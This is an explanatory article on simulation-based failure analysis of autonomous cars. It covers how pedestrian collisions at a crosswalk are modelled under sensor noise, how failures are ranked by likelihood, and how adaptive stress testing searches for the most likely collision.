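# Failure analysis of autonomous cars: pedestrian collisions under probabilistic models of sensor noise and other road users

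## How an autonomous car and a pedestrian are modelled together

Failure analysis of autonomous cars is the study of how self-driving cars crash and how likely each kind of crash is. Engineers do much of this work in simulation because serious failures are rare and they cannot stage dangerous encounters on public roads. A collision with a pedestrian depends on the car, its sensors, the person and any other traffic, so researchers put all of them into one model and advance it in small time steps. The approach came from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes it for an aircraft collision avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapts it to a car approaching a crosswalk.

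At that crosswalk, a car travels along an otherwise empty two-lane neighbourhood road at 25 miles per hour (11.17 metres per second) while a pedestrian stands at the kerb. In the published runs, the pedestrian is already walking at 1.4 metres per second, starting two or four metres short of the centre of the car's lane. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) repeats the scene with the car 35 metres away and travelling slightly faster, at 11.7 metres per second. At 11.17 metres per second, the car covers 35 metres in 3.1 seconds, and the pedestrian walks four metres in 2.9 seconds, so whether they collide depends on what happens in about three seconds.

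### One control cycle

The car repeats a short cycle many times during those seconds. Its sensors measure the surroundings, a program called a tracker smooths the measurements, a planner chooses how to steer and brake, and the car moves. The pedestrian and any other traffic move too, so the next cycle starts from a changed scene.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the American robotaxi company's account of its own system, describes three main kinds of sensor. Lidar scans the scene with laser beams and produces a three-dimensional outline of whatever reflects them. Cameras supply colour and lettering, such as the colour of a traffic light or the words on a sign. Radar measures how fast things move and works through rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view. The sensor suite that Waymo (2024) announced for its current generation of cars has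 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with a stated range of up to 500 metres. Some of the lidars cover only short distances and add accurate distance measurements to the camera images, which Waymo (2026) calls critical near pedestrians and cyclists. These manufacturer accounts describe what the sensors do well, but a model of collisions also needs the size of the sensors' errors.

In the crosswalk model, Koren and colleagues describe the pedestrian by position and velocity, each measured along the road and across it. They add a random error to each of these four values, and the car's software receives only the results.

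Raw readings jump about from one cycle to the next, and a car that acted on each of them would brake and release at random. A tracker therefore combines each new reading with a prediction based on earlier ones. Koren and colleagues use an alpha-beta tracker, an old and simple kind. In its textbook form, it predicts the pedestrian's position from the last estimates of position and velocity, then corrects both estimates using the difference between the reading and the prediction. The position estimate shifts by α times that difference, and the velocity estimate by β times the difference divided by the length of the time step. Koren and colleagues set α to 0.85 and β to 0.005. If the prediction is 2.00 metres from the lane centre and the reading is 2.20, the new position estimate is 2.17 metres, while the velocity estimate, with a time step of a tenth of a second, changes by only 0.01 metres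 per second. With these settings, the position estimate follows the sensor closely, including its noise, but a velocity estimate built from positions alone would change slowly when someone starts walking. They also pass velocity readings through the tracker, which gives their car a second way to detect that movement.

The planner in the crosswalk scene is a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for how a driver follows the car ahead. It sets the car's acceleration from its speed, the gap in front and the rate at which the gap is closing. On an open road, it holds the desired speed of 25 miles per hour. Koren and colleagues modified it to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. Because a person on a crosswalk hardly moves along the road, the formula treats them like a stopped car and brings the vehicle to a halt. Pedestrians still on the kerb do not affect it.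 Koren and colleagues say the planner is not a safe driver, because they wanted to test a search method rather than build a good planner.

Commercial planners are more elaborate. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a self-driving truck planner that generates many long paths, selects among them using a hierarchy of rules, and refines the choice for safety and comfort. It also has separate safety overrides. The brakes still limit what any planner can do. Warner and colleagues use 7 metres per second squared as their truck's peak deceleration. A car braking at that rate from 11.17 metres per second needs 8.9 metres and 1.6 seconds to stop, not counting the time it takes to notice the pedestrian.

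In the model of Koren and colleagues, the pedestrian's acceleration is random with an average of zero, so a walking pedestrian tends to keep walking and a standing one tends to stay still. The probabilities don't depend on how far away the car is or whether it is braking. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour could depend on the car's position and on the pedestrian's attention. Other simulators let road users react to the car. Waymo distinguishes this closed-loop simulation from replaying recorded traffic, in which the other vehicles keep to their recorded paths even if the car under test brakes or swerves.

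Current cars do not all divide the work into these steps. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which one large model fuses the sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car, and a separate layer of software checks each path before the car follows it. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing single neural networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Such a network may contain no explicit list of pedestrian positions in which to plant an error, in which case a tester has to alter the camera or lidar data instead. Waymo (2026) has introduced a simulator, the Waymo World Model, that generates artificial camera and lidar data. The experiments of Koren and colleagues and of Warner and colleagues work at the simpler level of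 positions and velocities.

### The simulator and its terms

The *system under test* is the driving system that the tester examines, from processing sensor readings to choosing how to steer and brake. The *environment* is everything this system meets, including pedestrians, other vehicles, the road, the weather and errors in the sensor readings. Those errors count as part of the environment even though the sensors are on the car, because they reach the driving software from outside, as the pedestrian's movements do. Koren and colleagues use a slightly narrower definition and count only the planner, not the tracker, as the system under test. The wider definition is more useful for explaining a collision, because a slow tracker can cause one just as a poor planner can.

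A *state* is a complete description of the scene at one instant. At the crosswalk, it consists of the positions and velocities of the car and the pedestrian, and whatever the tracker and planner carry over from the previous cycle. A *disturbance* is a random quantity in the environment at one time step. Koren and colleagues use six for each pedestrian: two components of acceleration, two errors in measured velocity and two in measured position. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* gives weather as another example.

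A *simulator* is a program that draws disturbances at random and advances the scene step by step. In each step at the crosswalk, the program draws an acceleration for the pedestrian, say 0.3 metres per second squared toward the road, and updates the pedestrian's position. It then draws four sensor errors and adds them to the true position and velocity. The tracker smooths the result, the planner returns an acceleration for the car, and the program moves the car. If the car and pedestrian have not touched, the program begins the next step, up to a fixed limit. Koren and colleagues tried limits of 50, 75 and 100 steps and found that only 100 covered the whole encounter.

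In symbols, if sₜ is the state at step t and xₜ the disturbance, the simulator computes

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, xₜ).

The function f is deterministic, so the same starting state and the same disturbances always produce the same outcome. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) explicitly assumes that the disturbances account for all the randomness in the environment. A tester can therefore replay a simulated collision exactly by keeping just the seeds, the starting numbers from which a computer generates its random draws.

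A *trajectory* is the sequence of states from the start of a scenario to its end. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) also includes the car's actions, its observations and the disturbances in the trajectory. The *failure event* is the set of states that count as failure, here any state in which the car hits a pedestrian. A tester may choose a narrower set, such as impacts above a certain speed.

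A *black box* is a system that a tester can run but whose inner workings they do not use. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to systems whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about. Engineers can prove certain properties of a small neural network by analysing its weights, but networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large for this. Warner and colleagues treated the trucking software as a black box, exchanging messages with it and leaving its code alone. Waymo uses the term differently, to criticise driving systems whose decisions nobody can explain. A tester may treat even a well-understood system as a black box because running it is easier than analysing it.

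### Densities, logarithms and learning

Errors and accelerations vary continuously, so the probability that a position error is exactly 0.2 metres is zero. A probability model instead gives each value a *density*. Multiplying the density by the width of a narrow interval around the value gives the probability that a draw falls in that interval. Unlike a probability, a density can be greater than one.

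Koren and colleagues and Warner and colleagues both use the *normal distribution*, the familiar bell-shaped curve. When its average is zero, its density at a value x is

p(x) = exp(−x² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)).

The *standard deviation* σ sets the width of the bell. About 68 per cent of draws fall within one standard deviation of the average, 95 per cent within two and 99.7 per cent within three. Warner and colleagues let σ grow with distance. For errors along the road, it is 1 metre plus 0.02 metres for every metre to the other vehicle. At 35 metres, σ is 1.7 metres, so about one reading in twenty would be wrong by more than 3.4 metres. They chose these figures as an upper bound, the worst performance that a safety specification would permit, and did not measure them on a real sensor.

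Densities allow a comparison between one disturbance and another. An error of three standard deviations has a density about 90 times lower than no error at all. To compare whole trajectories, the tester has to combine many disturbances, and the usual way to do so is to assume *independence*: knowing one draw does not change the probabilities for another. The density of two independent draws together is the product of their separate densities. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one time step to the next, given the state at each step, so the density of a sequence is

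p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

where the upright bar means "given". The assumption keeps the arithmetic simple, though a real sensor that misplaces a pedestrian once may well do so again in the next reading.

The density of a 100-step run with six disturbances per step is a product of 600 factors. If each factor were 0.1, the product would be 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, which is too small for a standard double-precision number and is rounded to zero. Adding the natural logarithms of the factors avoids this problem and gives a total of about −1,382. The ranking of trajectories stays the same because the logarithm increases with the density.

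For a normal distribution the logarithm has a simple form:

log p(x) = −x² / 2σ² − log(σ√(2π)).

If σ is fixed, the last term is the same for every draw, so two runs of equal length differ only in the sum of their squared disturbances, with each disturbance measured in standard deviations. One error of three standard deviations adds 9 to that sum and ten errors of one standard deviation add 10, so the ten smaller errors are slightly less likely than the single large one. Runs of different lengths are harder to compare because every extra step adds a term. Warner and colleagues caution that their totals for collisions stop at the moment of impact, while their totals for runs without a collision cover the full duration.

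In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that increase its total numerical reward. Waymo trains its driving software this way in simulation. In a search for failures, the learning program instead controls the environment and chooses the disturbances. Lee and colleagues reward the program for reaching a failure and, at each earlier step, add the log probability density of the disturbance it chose. The most likely trajectory that ends in failure therefore receives the highest total reward.

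### Kinds of evidence

Corso and colleagues separate three questions that a simulator can help to answer: whether the system can fail, which failure is most likely, and how probable failure is. Simulated searches address the first two and probability estimation addresses the third, in each case only under the model's assumptions. Formal argument can go further than a search and prove that no collision is possible, provided the car and its surroundings are simple enough to describe mathematically. Rules about fault and foreseeability help to decide which simulated collisions a competent driver would have avoided. Measurements of real sensors and pedestrians show whether the model's probability densities are realistic. Crash investigations establish what happened in a particular collision, including causes that nobody had thought to simulate, and fleet records give the rate of collisions over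 the miles actually driven.

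## Why the car cannot be analysed alone, and why likelihood matters

Lee and colleagues base adaptive stress testing on two claims. The first is that collisions arise from a sequence of interactions between a car and its surroundings, so engineers have to analyse the two together. The second is that a tester can almost always find some sequence of events that ends in a collision, so the probability of each sequence matters. The crosswalk example, in which the car travels at 11.17 metres per second, illustrates both claims.

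### A collision that neither cause produces alone

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 11.17 metres per second and stops in its path. If the car brakes at once at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 11.17² / (2 × 6) = 10.4 metres to stop, and it stops 1.6 metres short of the pedestrian. If a sensor error delays braking by 0.2 seconds, the car covers 2.234 metres before it begins to slow, which leaves 9.766 metres. It then hits the pedestrian at √(11.17² − 2 × 6 × 9.766), or about 2.8 metres per second.

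The collision requires both the pedestrian's step and the sensor error, because without the error the car stops in time and without the step nobody is in the road. Testing the parts separately would miss the problem, since the planner passes with perfect sensors and a bench test of the sensor would record a delay of 0.2 seconds without showing whether it matters. The longest harmless delay is 0.14 seconds for a pedestrian who appears at 12 metres, 0.41 seconds at 15 metres and only 0.05 seconds at 11 metres. At 10 metres the car hits the pedestrian even if it reacts instantly. Engineers can still write a separate requirement for the sensor, but to choose the number they need to know the car's speed, how well it brakes and how close to it people step out.

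The outcome also depends on what the pedestrian does next. The impact comes 1.6 seconds after the pedestrian steps into the road. In that time, someone who keeps walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.2 metres, roughly the width of a car, and may get clear. Seeing the car brake may influence whether the person walks on or freezes, and that choice changes what the sensors measure in the next cycle. Lee and colleagues are concerned with this kind of sequential interaction.

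Corso and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the safety requirement. A rule that the car must not collide with pedestrians concerns both the car and the pedestrians, so a description of the car alone is not enough to determine whether the rule holds.

Analysing everything together makes the problem much larger. Even if each of the 600 random numbers in a 100-step crosswalk run could take only two values, there would be 2⁶⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, possible runs. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) warns that reducing the problem by simulating fewer road users or restricting what they can do may remove the complexity that produces rare but important failures. For example, a simulation with perfect sensors would never show the collision at 12 metres.

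### Ranking collisions by likelihood

Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane too late for any response. Similarly, if a pedestrian steps out five metres ahead of the crosswalk car, the car hits them at about 8 metres per second, however good its sensors and planner are. Many simulators allow such events because they use normal distributions, which give every sensor error and every acceleration some positive density, however extreme. If any combination of disturbances can produce a collision, the model allows it, so reporting only that the car can crash tells its designers very little.

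Probabilities help to separate the collisions that deserve attention from the rest. Consider two ways to reach a collision, in runs of equal length with the same number of disturbances. On the sensor route, three position errors are each two standard deviations from zero. On the pedestrian route, three accelerations are each five standard deviations from zero. All other disturbances are zero. A disturbance of k standard deviations lowers the log density by k²/2 compared with no disturbance, so the costs are:

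sensor route: 3 × 2² / 2 = 6

pedestrian route: 3 × 5² / 2 = 37.5

The difference is 31.5, so the sensor route's density is higher by a factor of e³¹·⁵, or about 50 trillion. An engineer with limited time should therefore look at that route first. In the crosswalk experiment of *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, position errors have a variance of 0.1, so two standard deviations is 0.63 metres.

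A ratio of densities differs from a ratio of frequencies because a density describes one exact sequence, while a frequency covers a range of sequences. Suppose the car crashes whenever all three sensor errors exceed two standard deviations in the harmful direction, which has a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. Suppose it also crashes whenever all three accelerations exceed five standard deviations in the harmful direction, which has a probability of about 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰. Crashes from sensor errors are then 5 × 10¹⁴ times as frequent as crashes from accelerations, which is ten times the ratio of the densities. Sensor errors are the more likely cause by both measures here, but the two measures do not always give the same order.

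Lee and colleagues state the goal of the search as an optimisation problem:

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T₋₁ | s_T₋₁)

subject to s_T being in E.

E is the failure event and T is the step at which the run ends. A run qualifies only if its last state is in E, which excludes even very probable near misses but allows any collision, however improbable. The most likely failure is the qualifying run with the highest product.

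Lee and colleagues look for the most probable failure, whereas most earlier work on *falsification* looks for any run that breaks a safety requirement. Many falsification methods use *robustness*, which measures how far a run stays from breaking the requirement and falls below zero once it does. If the requirement is to keep more than a certain distance from pedestrians, robustness is the smallest distance during the run minus the required distance. These methods search for the run with the lowest robustness, regardless of how likely that run is.

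### Most likely failure, failure distribution and failure probability

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer give two reasons for seeking the most likely failure. It shows engineers a way the system can fail, so they can correct it, and its probability is an upper bound on the probability of any other single failure trajectory. It does not limit how often the car fails overall, because the probabilities of many less likely failures can add up to a large total.

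A small hypothetical case with ordinary probabilities shows the difference. Only eleven trajectories in a scenario end in a collision. In one, the sensors miss the pedestrian altogether. In the other ten, the pedestrian hesitates at the kerb and then walks out, each time at a slightly different moment.

| Cause | Trajectories | Probability of each | Total probability | Share of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
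| Missed pedestrian | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 29% |
| Hesitating pedestrian | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 71% |

The most likely failure is the missed pedestrian, which is four times as likely as any other failure trajectory. The probabilities of all eleven trajectories add up to the failure probability, 0.0014, or about one run in 700. Dividing each probability by 0.0014 gives the failure distribution, which sums to one and is shown as shares in the last column. An engineer who saw only the most likely failure would repair the detector, which would not prevent the other 71 per cent of collisions.

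For a general trajectory τ, the failure distribution is

p(τ | failure) = p(τ) / P(failure) if τ ends in failure, and 0 otherwise,

where P(failure) is the failure probability, found by adding or integrating p(τ) over all failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* describes p(τ) as the distribution that engineers expect in operation. It also points out that nobody can compute the failure distribution exactly for a complex system, because trajectories have too many dimensions. Testers therefore approximate it with samples. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) notes that this distribution would also be the best one to sample from when estimating failure probability.

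Failures may form several separate groups, and a search for the single best trajectory can miss all but one. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* illustrates this with a number drawn from a standard normal distribution, where failure means a value above 5 or below −5. The most likely failures lie at these two thresholds and have equal density, so an optimiser that stops at one misses the other group. At a crosswalk, the equivalent would be a car that hits pedestrians both when its sensors place them too far to the left and when they place them too far to the right. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) makes the same criticism of optimisation methods and uses a generative model to sample many different failures.

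### Why the likeliest trajectory is not a typical one

With hundreds of disturbances, the trajectory of highest density also looks unlike anything a tester would see in a random run. In that trajectory, every disturbance is zero. In a random run, the square of each disturbance, measured in standard deviations, averages one. For 600 disturbances, the squares add up to about 600, and the log density is about 300 units below that of the undisturbed run.

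*StressDream* (2026), which uses video-generating models to evaluate control systems, explains that random draws from a standard normal distribution in D dimensions lie in a thin shell about √D from the centre, or about 24.5 for 600 dimensions. The density is highest at the centre, but the region around it is so small that a random draw almost never lands there. *Bayesian inference* (2024), a paper on statistical methods, reports a similar check with 100,000 random vectors of 30 numbers each. None lay close to a coordinate axis, meaning that none had one large value and almost nothing elsewhere.

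The collision on the sensor route has this unusual form, with three errors and 597 zeros. Its total penalty is 6 units, compared with about 300 for an ordinary, uneventful run. Judged by density alone, the collision would appear far more likely than a normal drive, which is absurd as a claim about how often each happens. The trajectory is still useful as a simplified picture of a cause, because it keeps only the three errors that matter. If ordinary noise does not prevent the crash, collisions of the same type will contain similar errors mixed with many small, irrelevant ones.

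### Units, duration and severity

Density also depends on the units of measurement. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the density at zero is 3.99 per metre and its logarithm is 1.38. In centimetres, the standard deviation is 10, the density is 0.0399 per centimetre and the logarithm is −3.22. If two runs have equal length, changing the units shifts both totals by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

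When runs differ in length, their ranking by log density can depend on the units of measurement. If all six disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1 in their own units, each extra undisturbed step adds 6 × 1.38 = 8.3 to the log density. Four extra steps add 33.2, more than the 31.5 that separated the sensor route from the pedestrian route. A collision that requires three extreme accelerations would then outrank one that requires three modest sensor errors, just because it takes four steps longer. In centimetres and the corresponding units of speed and acceleration, each extra step instead subtracts 19.3, which favours the shorter run.

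Koren and colleagues avoid this effect by using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the size of a disturbance in standard deviations. Its value is the same in metres and centimetres, and it is zero for an undisturbed step, so adding undisturbed steps to a run does not change the total. Another solution is to continue every run to the same time limit and include the draws after the collision.

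Even after rescaling, the most likely failure can depend on which variables the tester uses to describe the scene. For example, a pedestrian might hesitate before crossing, with a delay in seconds whose logarithm is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The density of the logarithm peaks at a delay of one second, but the density of the delay itself peaks at 0.78 seconds. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2017) explains that when the variables change, densities and volumes change in opposite directions, and only their product, the probability of a region, stays the same. The failure probability is therefore the same whichever variables the tester chooses.

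Severity plays no part in the ranking either. In the example at 12 metres, a delay of 0.15 seconds leads to an impact at 0.9 metres per second, and a delay of 0.3 seconds leads to one at 4.6 metres per second. If longer delays are rarer, the most likely collision is one in which the car barely touches the pedestrian. Such results are common because the smallest disturbance that causes a failure usually only just causes it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they do not distinguish between degrees of failure. Once their program finds a collision, it searches only for more probable ones. A tester who cares about serious injuries can narrow the failure event, for example to impacts above 5 metres per second, and run the search again. Comparing a common minor collision with a rare fatal one requires an estimate of the harm each type causes as well as its probability.

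A likely collision may still be unavoidable. Lee and colleagues partly address this with *differential* stress testing, which runs two driving systems side by side and searches for the most likely failure that occurs with the new system but not the older one. This leaves out collisions that occur with both systems, some of which may still be the car's fault.

### How errors in the model change the ranking

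Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer warn that adaptive stress testing needs accurate models of everyone in the scene. The ranking of the two routes to a collision depends on those models. Suppose the true standard deviation of the sensor errors is half what the tester assumed, and that of the accelerations is twice as large as assumed. The same three sensor errors are then each four standard deviations from zero, and the same three accelerations are each 2.5. Half the sum of the squared deviations is 24 for the sensor route and 9.4 for the pedestrian route, so the pedestrian route now has about two million times the probability density of the sensor route. Errors of a factor of two in the two standard deviations have reversed a ranking that favoured the sensor route by a factor of 50 trillion.

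The structure of the noise model matters as much as its parameters. Suppose a single reflection shifts three consecutive position readings by the same amount. The penalty for these errors is 2 units if the model treats them as one random event, but 6 if it treats them as independent. With twenty shifted readings, the penalty is still 2 units for a single event but rises to 40 under independence. A search that assumes independence will therefore tend to overlook lasting sensor faults.

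A model can also make ordinary human behaviour very unlikely. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* gives one component of the pedestrian's acceleration a variance of 0.1 and the other a variance of 0.01. Someone who goes from standing still to 1.4 metres per second in one second accelerates at 1.4 metres per second squared, which is 4.4 standard deviations even with the larger variance. If each time step lasts a tenth of a second, ten such accelerations in a row lower the natural log-likelihood by 98 compared with no acceleration. The model may suit a person who is already walking, but it makes setting off from the kerb at a normal pace extremely unlikely.

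Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer add that a search can settle on a local optimum, a failure that is more likely than those close to it but less likely than some other failure. So the trajectory it reports may not be the most likely failure, even under the tester's own model.

### Formal verification and search

*Formal verification* is the use of mathematics to prove that a system meets a requirement. The stopping distance gives a miniature example. A car at speed v that starts to brake after a delay of at most r, with deceleration b, stops within

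v × r + v² / 2b.

A car travelling at 11.17 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, stops in 12.63 metres. It therefore cannot hit anyone who steps into its path more than 12.63 metres ahead and does not move towards it. This proof covers infinitely many trajectories without using probabilities, but it depends on its assumptions. On a wet road the brakes may not deliver 6 metres per second squared, and a sensor may miss the pedestrian for longer than 0.2 seconds.

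For more complicated systems, engineers use computers to construct the proof or to check every possible case. Lee and colleagues point out that exhaustive methods are hard to apply to large systems, so engineers often simplify the model or verify only part of the system. If a program fails to find a proof, the requirement might still hold.

*Reachability analysis* is a form of verification that calculates every state a system could reach. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the crosswalk car takes 1.9 seconds to stop. In that time, a pedestrian who can move at up to 3 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere within 5.6 metres of the starting point. A car that had to stay out of that whole area would slow down for almost everyone on the pavement.

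A planner can avoid such excessive caution by assuming that people follow traffic rules. *SanDRA* (2025) applies reachability analysis to driving decisions proposed by a large language model. It guarantees that the car will not collide as long as other road users follow the assumed traffic rules and the model's other assumptions hold. The guarantee does not cover a pedestrian who runs out when the rules require waiting.

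Sensor noise needs a similar limit. *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems*, a 2025 JuliaCon talk, demonstrates reachability with bounded noise for two aircraft on a collision course. A normal distribution has no bound, so a tester who wants a proof has to cut it off somewhere. A cut at three standard deviations excludes only 0.27 per cent of draws, but in a run with 600 draws there is an 80 per cent chance that at least one exceeds the limit, so the proof covers only a fifth of all runs. With a cut at five standard deviations, about one run in 2,900 exceeds the limit. If the proof holds within that limit, the failure probability under the model is at most one in 2,900, even if every run outside the limit ends in a collision.

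A search needs much less knowledge of the system. Lee and colleagues require only a simulator that can produce the next state, so a tester can include complete driving software without describing it mathematically. However, a search that finds no collision does not prove that none exists. Corso and colleagues say that confidence grows with more sampling, but that complete coverage of a black box might need an infinite number of runs.

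The two approaches can work together, and *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, places them in one framework. It first formulates the problem, then covers sampling methods for finding failures and estimating their probability, followed by reachability, methods for explaining a system's behaviour, and runtime monitoring, which means checking a system while it operates. Stanford University's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* has a similar order and begins with fitting models to data and checking them. Both the probabilities in a search and the limits in a proof depend on this step.

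Runtime monitoring makes verification a smaller task because the monitor does not have to consider every situation a car might meet. *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) describes a monitor that takes the current estimates of where the car and the pedestrians are and calculates whether the car could become unsafe within a fixed time. It uses the pedestrians' likely intentions to narrow the possibilities. The position estimates still come from the car's sensors, so the calculation leaves out any pedestrian the sensors have missed.

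## Simulated searches for the most likely collision at a crosswalk

In *adaptive stress testing*, a learning program chooses the disturbances in a simulation to cause the most likely failure. Koren and colleagues presented a crosswalk experiment using this method at a conference in 2018. Later studies reused its scene and parts of its reward formula, so mistakes in the experiment affect their results too.

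### Origin in aircraft collision avoidance

Large passenger aircraft carry equipment that detects nearby traffic and tells the pilot to climb or descend. Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, the intended replacement for the existing system, TCAS. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres, which followed a statistical model of air traffic built from radar data.

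The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond, so an instruction that had been correct now steered them towards each other. With three aircraft, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received the same instruction to climb and kept closing horizontally without separating vertically. The ACAS X developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it. Given the same computing time as the tree search, ordinary random simulation found no near collisions in two-aircraft encounters.

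Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X and TCAS in differential stress tests. The search returned 27,000 runs in each direction, including 28 near collisions with ACAS X that TCAS avoided and 39 with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. Because the search targets failures, these counts do not measure how often either system fails in the air, but ACAS X also did better in random simulations by other researchers.

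### The three-part reward

The learning program receives a reward at each step of a run. Lee and colleagues define it in three parts:

R = B if the run ends in a failure

R = −d if the run ends without a failure

R = log p(x | s) at every earlier step

B is a fixed bonus. The miss distance d measures how close the run came to a failure, for example the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian. Including d speeds up the search considerably, because the program can rank a run that passes half a metre from a pedestrian as closer to a collision than one that passes at five metres. The last term is the log density of the disturbance x in state s, so unlikely disturbances lower the total.

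Every run that ends in a failure receives the same bonus, so the totals of these runs differ only in the sum of the log densities. The most likely failure therefore scores highest.

This works only if the bonus, B, is large enough for the best failure to score higher than every miss. Suppose that without disturbances the car passes the pedestrian at half a metre, and that the most likely collision is the sensor route, whose three modest position errors lower the log density by 6 relative to the undisturbed run. The miss then scores −0.5 and the collision scores B − 6, so B has to exceed 5.5. If the only collision is the pedestrian route, with its three extreme accelerations, B has to exceed 37. Testers cannot know in advance how unlikely the failures are, so they choose a very large number.

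Lee and colleagues reach the right conclusion, but their derivation contains two errors. They justify replacing the sum of logarithms with a product by saying that the logarithm is convex. It is concave, and the step depends only on its being increasing. Their last line also adds the bonus to the product of the densities instead of to the logarithm of that product. Neither error changes which failure ranks highest when the bonus is large.

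Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer use an equivalent form of the reward, in which a collision earns zero and a miss incurs a large fixed penalty plus a term for the distance. This is the same as subtracting the collision bonus from every run. They recommend a reward at each step proportional to the log probability of the disturbance, but their own crosswalk example uses a different step reward.

### Returning to a state by replaying seeds

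A search improves on a promising run by going back to a point partway through and trying a different continuation. This is easy if the search program can save and restore the simulator's state. Lee and colleagues could not do this because they received the prototype as a compiled program whose state was hidden.

The search program controls the simulator's random number generator by supplying a seed at each step. The simulator uses the seed to draw the disturbances, and the same seed at the same point always gives the same draw. To return to the state after step 20, the program restarts the simulation and supplies the same 20 seeds. It can then try a new seed at step 21. The list of seeds therefore identifies the simulator's hidden state. The method works without access to the simulator's internal variables, but every random process in the simulator has to take its numbers from the seed, and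 each return repeats all the earlier steps.

Seeds also give the program only crude control over the disturbances. Seeds 1234 and 1235 produce unrelated disturbances, so the program cannot make a sensor error slightly smaller by changing the seed slightly. A single seed determines all the disturbances in a step. If it produces a useful pedestrian movement and a large, irrelevant sensor error, the program has to accept both or reject both.

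### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

*Monte Carlo tree search* stores its attempts as a branching tree. Each node is a point in the scenario that the program has reached, and each branch is a seed that it has tried from there. The program starts at the root and repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c × √(log N / n)

where Q is the average total reward of the runs through that branch, N is the number of visits to the node and n is the number of times the program has tried the branch. The constant c, which Lee and colleagues set to 100, controls how strongly the program favours branches it has seldom tried. Suppose one branch has averaged −80 over 50 tries and another −100 over 5 tries. Their values are −51.7 and −10.5, so the program follows the second branch, even though its average is worse, to find out more about it.

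When the program reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node there, completes the run with random seeds, and updates the averages along the path. Because there are so many possible seeds, a rule called *progressive widening* limits how many the program tries at each node. With the settings of Lee and colleagues, a node has about 25 different seeds after 100 visits, so the program revisits each one often enough to estimate its value. The best run is often found during a random completion, so the program records it separately.

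*Deep reinforcement learning* uses a neural network in place of the tree. In the crosswalk experiment, the network received the pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car and returned the mean of a normal distribution for each disturbance. The program ran a batch of simulations with disturbances drawn from these distributions. It then adjusted the network to raise the probability of disturbances that had led to better results than expected, keeping each adjustment small so that one unusual batch could not undo what the network had learned.

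Such a network can reduce a sensor error gradually from 0.3 metres to zero, which is impossible with seeds. However, this version needs to read the simulator's state, so it does not treat the simulator as a black box.

### The 2018 crosswalk experiment

Koren and colleagues ran both methods on the crosswalk model, which includes a modified Intelligent Driver Model, an alpha-beta tracker and six disturbances per pedestrian. The pedestrian's acceleration had a variance of 0.1 in the direction of crossing and 0.01 sideways, and each sensor error had a variance of 0.1.

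There were three scenarios:

- In scenario 1, one pedestrian starts 2 metres from the centre of the car's lane.
- In scenario 2, one pedestrian starts 4 metres from it.
- In scenario 3, a second pedestrian joins the one from scenario 1, starting 5 metres away on the other side and walking in the opposite direction.

All of them start at 1.4 metres per second according to the scenario definitions, although the description of the pedestrian model gives 1.5.

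The reward for a collision was zero. A run without a collision received a penalty of 10,000, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end. Each step before the end of a run carried a penalty of log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance of the disturbances from their average. Koren and colleagues measured the effort of each search by the number of simulator steps it ran, which does not depend on the speed of the computer.

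| Scenario | Tree search: simulator calls | Tree search: reward | Tree search: reward without sensor noise | Learning: simulator calls | Learning: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 491 million | −131 | −71 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| 2 | 1.85 million | −38 | −15 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| 3 | 1,610 million | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

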